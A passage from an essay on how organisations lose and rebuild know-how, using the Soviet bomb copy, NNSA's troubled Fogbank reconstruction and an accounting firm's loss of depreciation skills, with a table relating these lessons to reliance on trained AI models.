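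The historical evidence only partly supports this. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of an American bomb in 1949, four years after its spies obtained a detailed description. However, much of that time went into producing plutonium, which would have been slow even with experienced designers. People rebuilding the weapons would also know that such weapons work, and would have far better computers than the first designers had.

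### Fogbank

The factory that made Fogbank, a secret material in some American nuclear warheads, closed after 1989. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, decided to make more. According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on a journal published by the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, staff had to reconstruct the process from historical records and build a new plant.

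The new Fogbank was purer than the old and didn't work as intended. The old material had contained an impurity that turned out to be essential, so the staff had to change the process to put it back. They had a working process by 2008. The records were good enough to reproduce most of the method, but apparently did not show that the impurity mattered. A model trained on the old production logs would have had the same gap unless somebody had measured the impurity.

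*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the American government's audit office, GAO, put the extra cost at $69 million and the delay at a year or more. It blamed lost knowledge only in part. NNSA had recognised the risk and planned to practise in an existing pilot plant while it built a new plant, but it did not use the pilot plant as planned, and the new plant opened about a year late. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that NNSA only needed to give the work some emphasis.

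NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe, in a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). But it admitted that the retirement of experienced staff had made the work harder. Both accounts can be true, since an organization can keep a recipe but lose the experience needed to make it work in a new factory.

### The accountants who lost their software

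*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a northern European accounting firm that gave up its automated system for calculating depreciation, the yearly fall in value of assets such as buildings and machines. The calculation is difficult because the amount in a company's accounts can differ from the amount it reports for tax, and these differences build up over the years.

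In 2015, after seven years of use, the firm's managers replaced the software with a general system that lacked this function. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the figures did not match. Nobody had allocated the differences between the two sets of depreciation, which the old software had done automatically. Some accountants had not known that this step existed.

The firm had taken precautions. One employee attended outside courses and passed on what they learned, but left soon after the decision to drop the software. The program could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations because the results were always right.

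Consultants from the software's maker traced the missing amounts. The accountants studied old clients' records in an offline copy of the program and used its forms to work out its method. They also read the tax rules, solved example cases together, took compulsory courses and wrote manuals. By mid-2017 their skill was clearly improving.

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the firm, found only three employees who had used both systems. One of them had never done the work by hand and was learning it for the first time. The study relied on interviews and did not test anyone's skill, but the errors in the accounts are hard to dismiss.

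A firm that lost a trained model could have a harder time than the accountants, who were recovering rules that people had written and that some of the maker's staff still understood. A trained model may have no such rules to recover. If a copy still runs, newcomers can at least study its answers, as the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's.

The table compares what an organisation can do depending on where its know-how remains. "Model only" means the model still works but nobody can do the job without it.

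| Know-how remains with | Correction | Fallback | Rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners only | Good: they can recognise a bad result and demonstrate a better one | Good: they already work by hand, if there are enough of them | Good: they can teach newcomers or provide records for a new model |
| Practitioners and a model | Best: tests find the doubtful cases and people judge them | Good if people practise, poor if they only watch | Best: people can explain and demonstrate, and the model provides examples |
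| Model only | Weak, unless instruments can measure success: nobody can say what a good decision would have been | None by hand: only a backup system or a shutdown | Partial: newcomers can study its answers, but it may be wrong about new conditions |
| Neither | None: there is no working system to correct | None: nobody can do the job | Slow: people must experiment, using old documents and samples |
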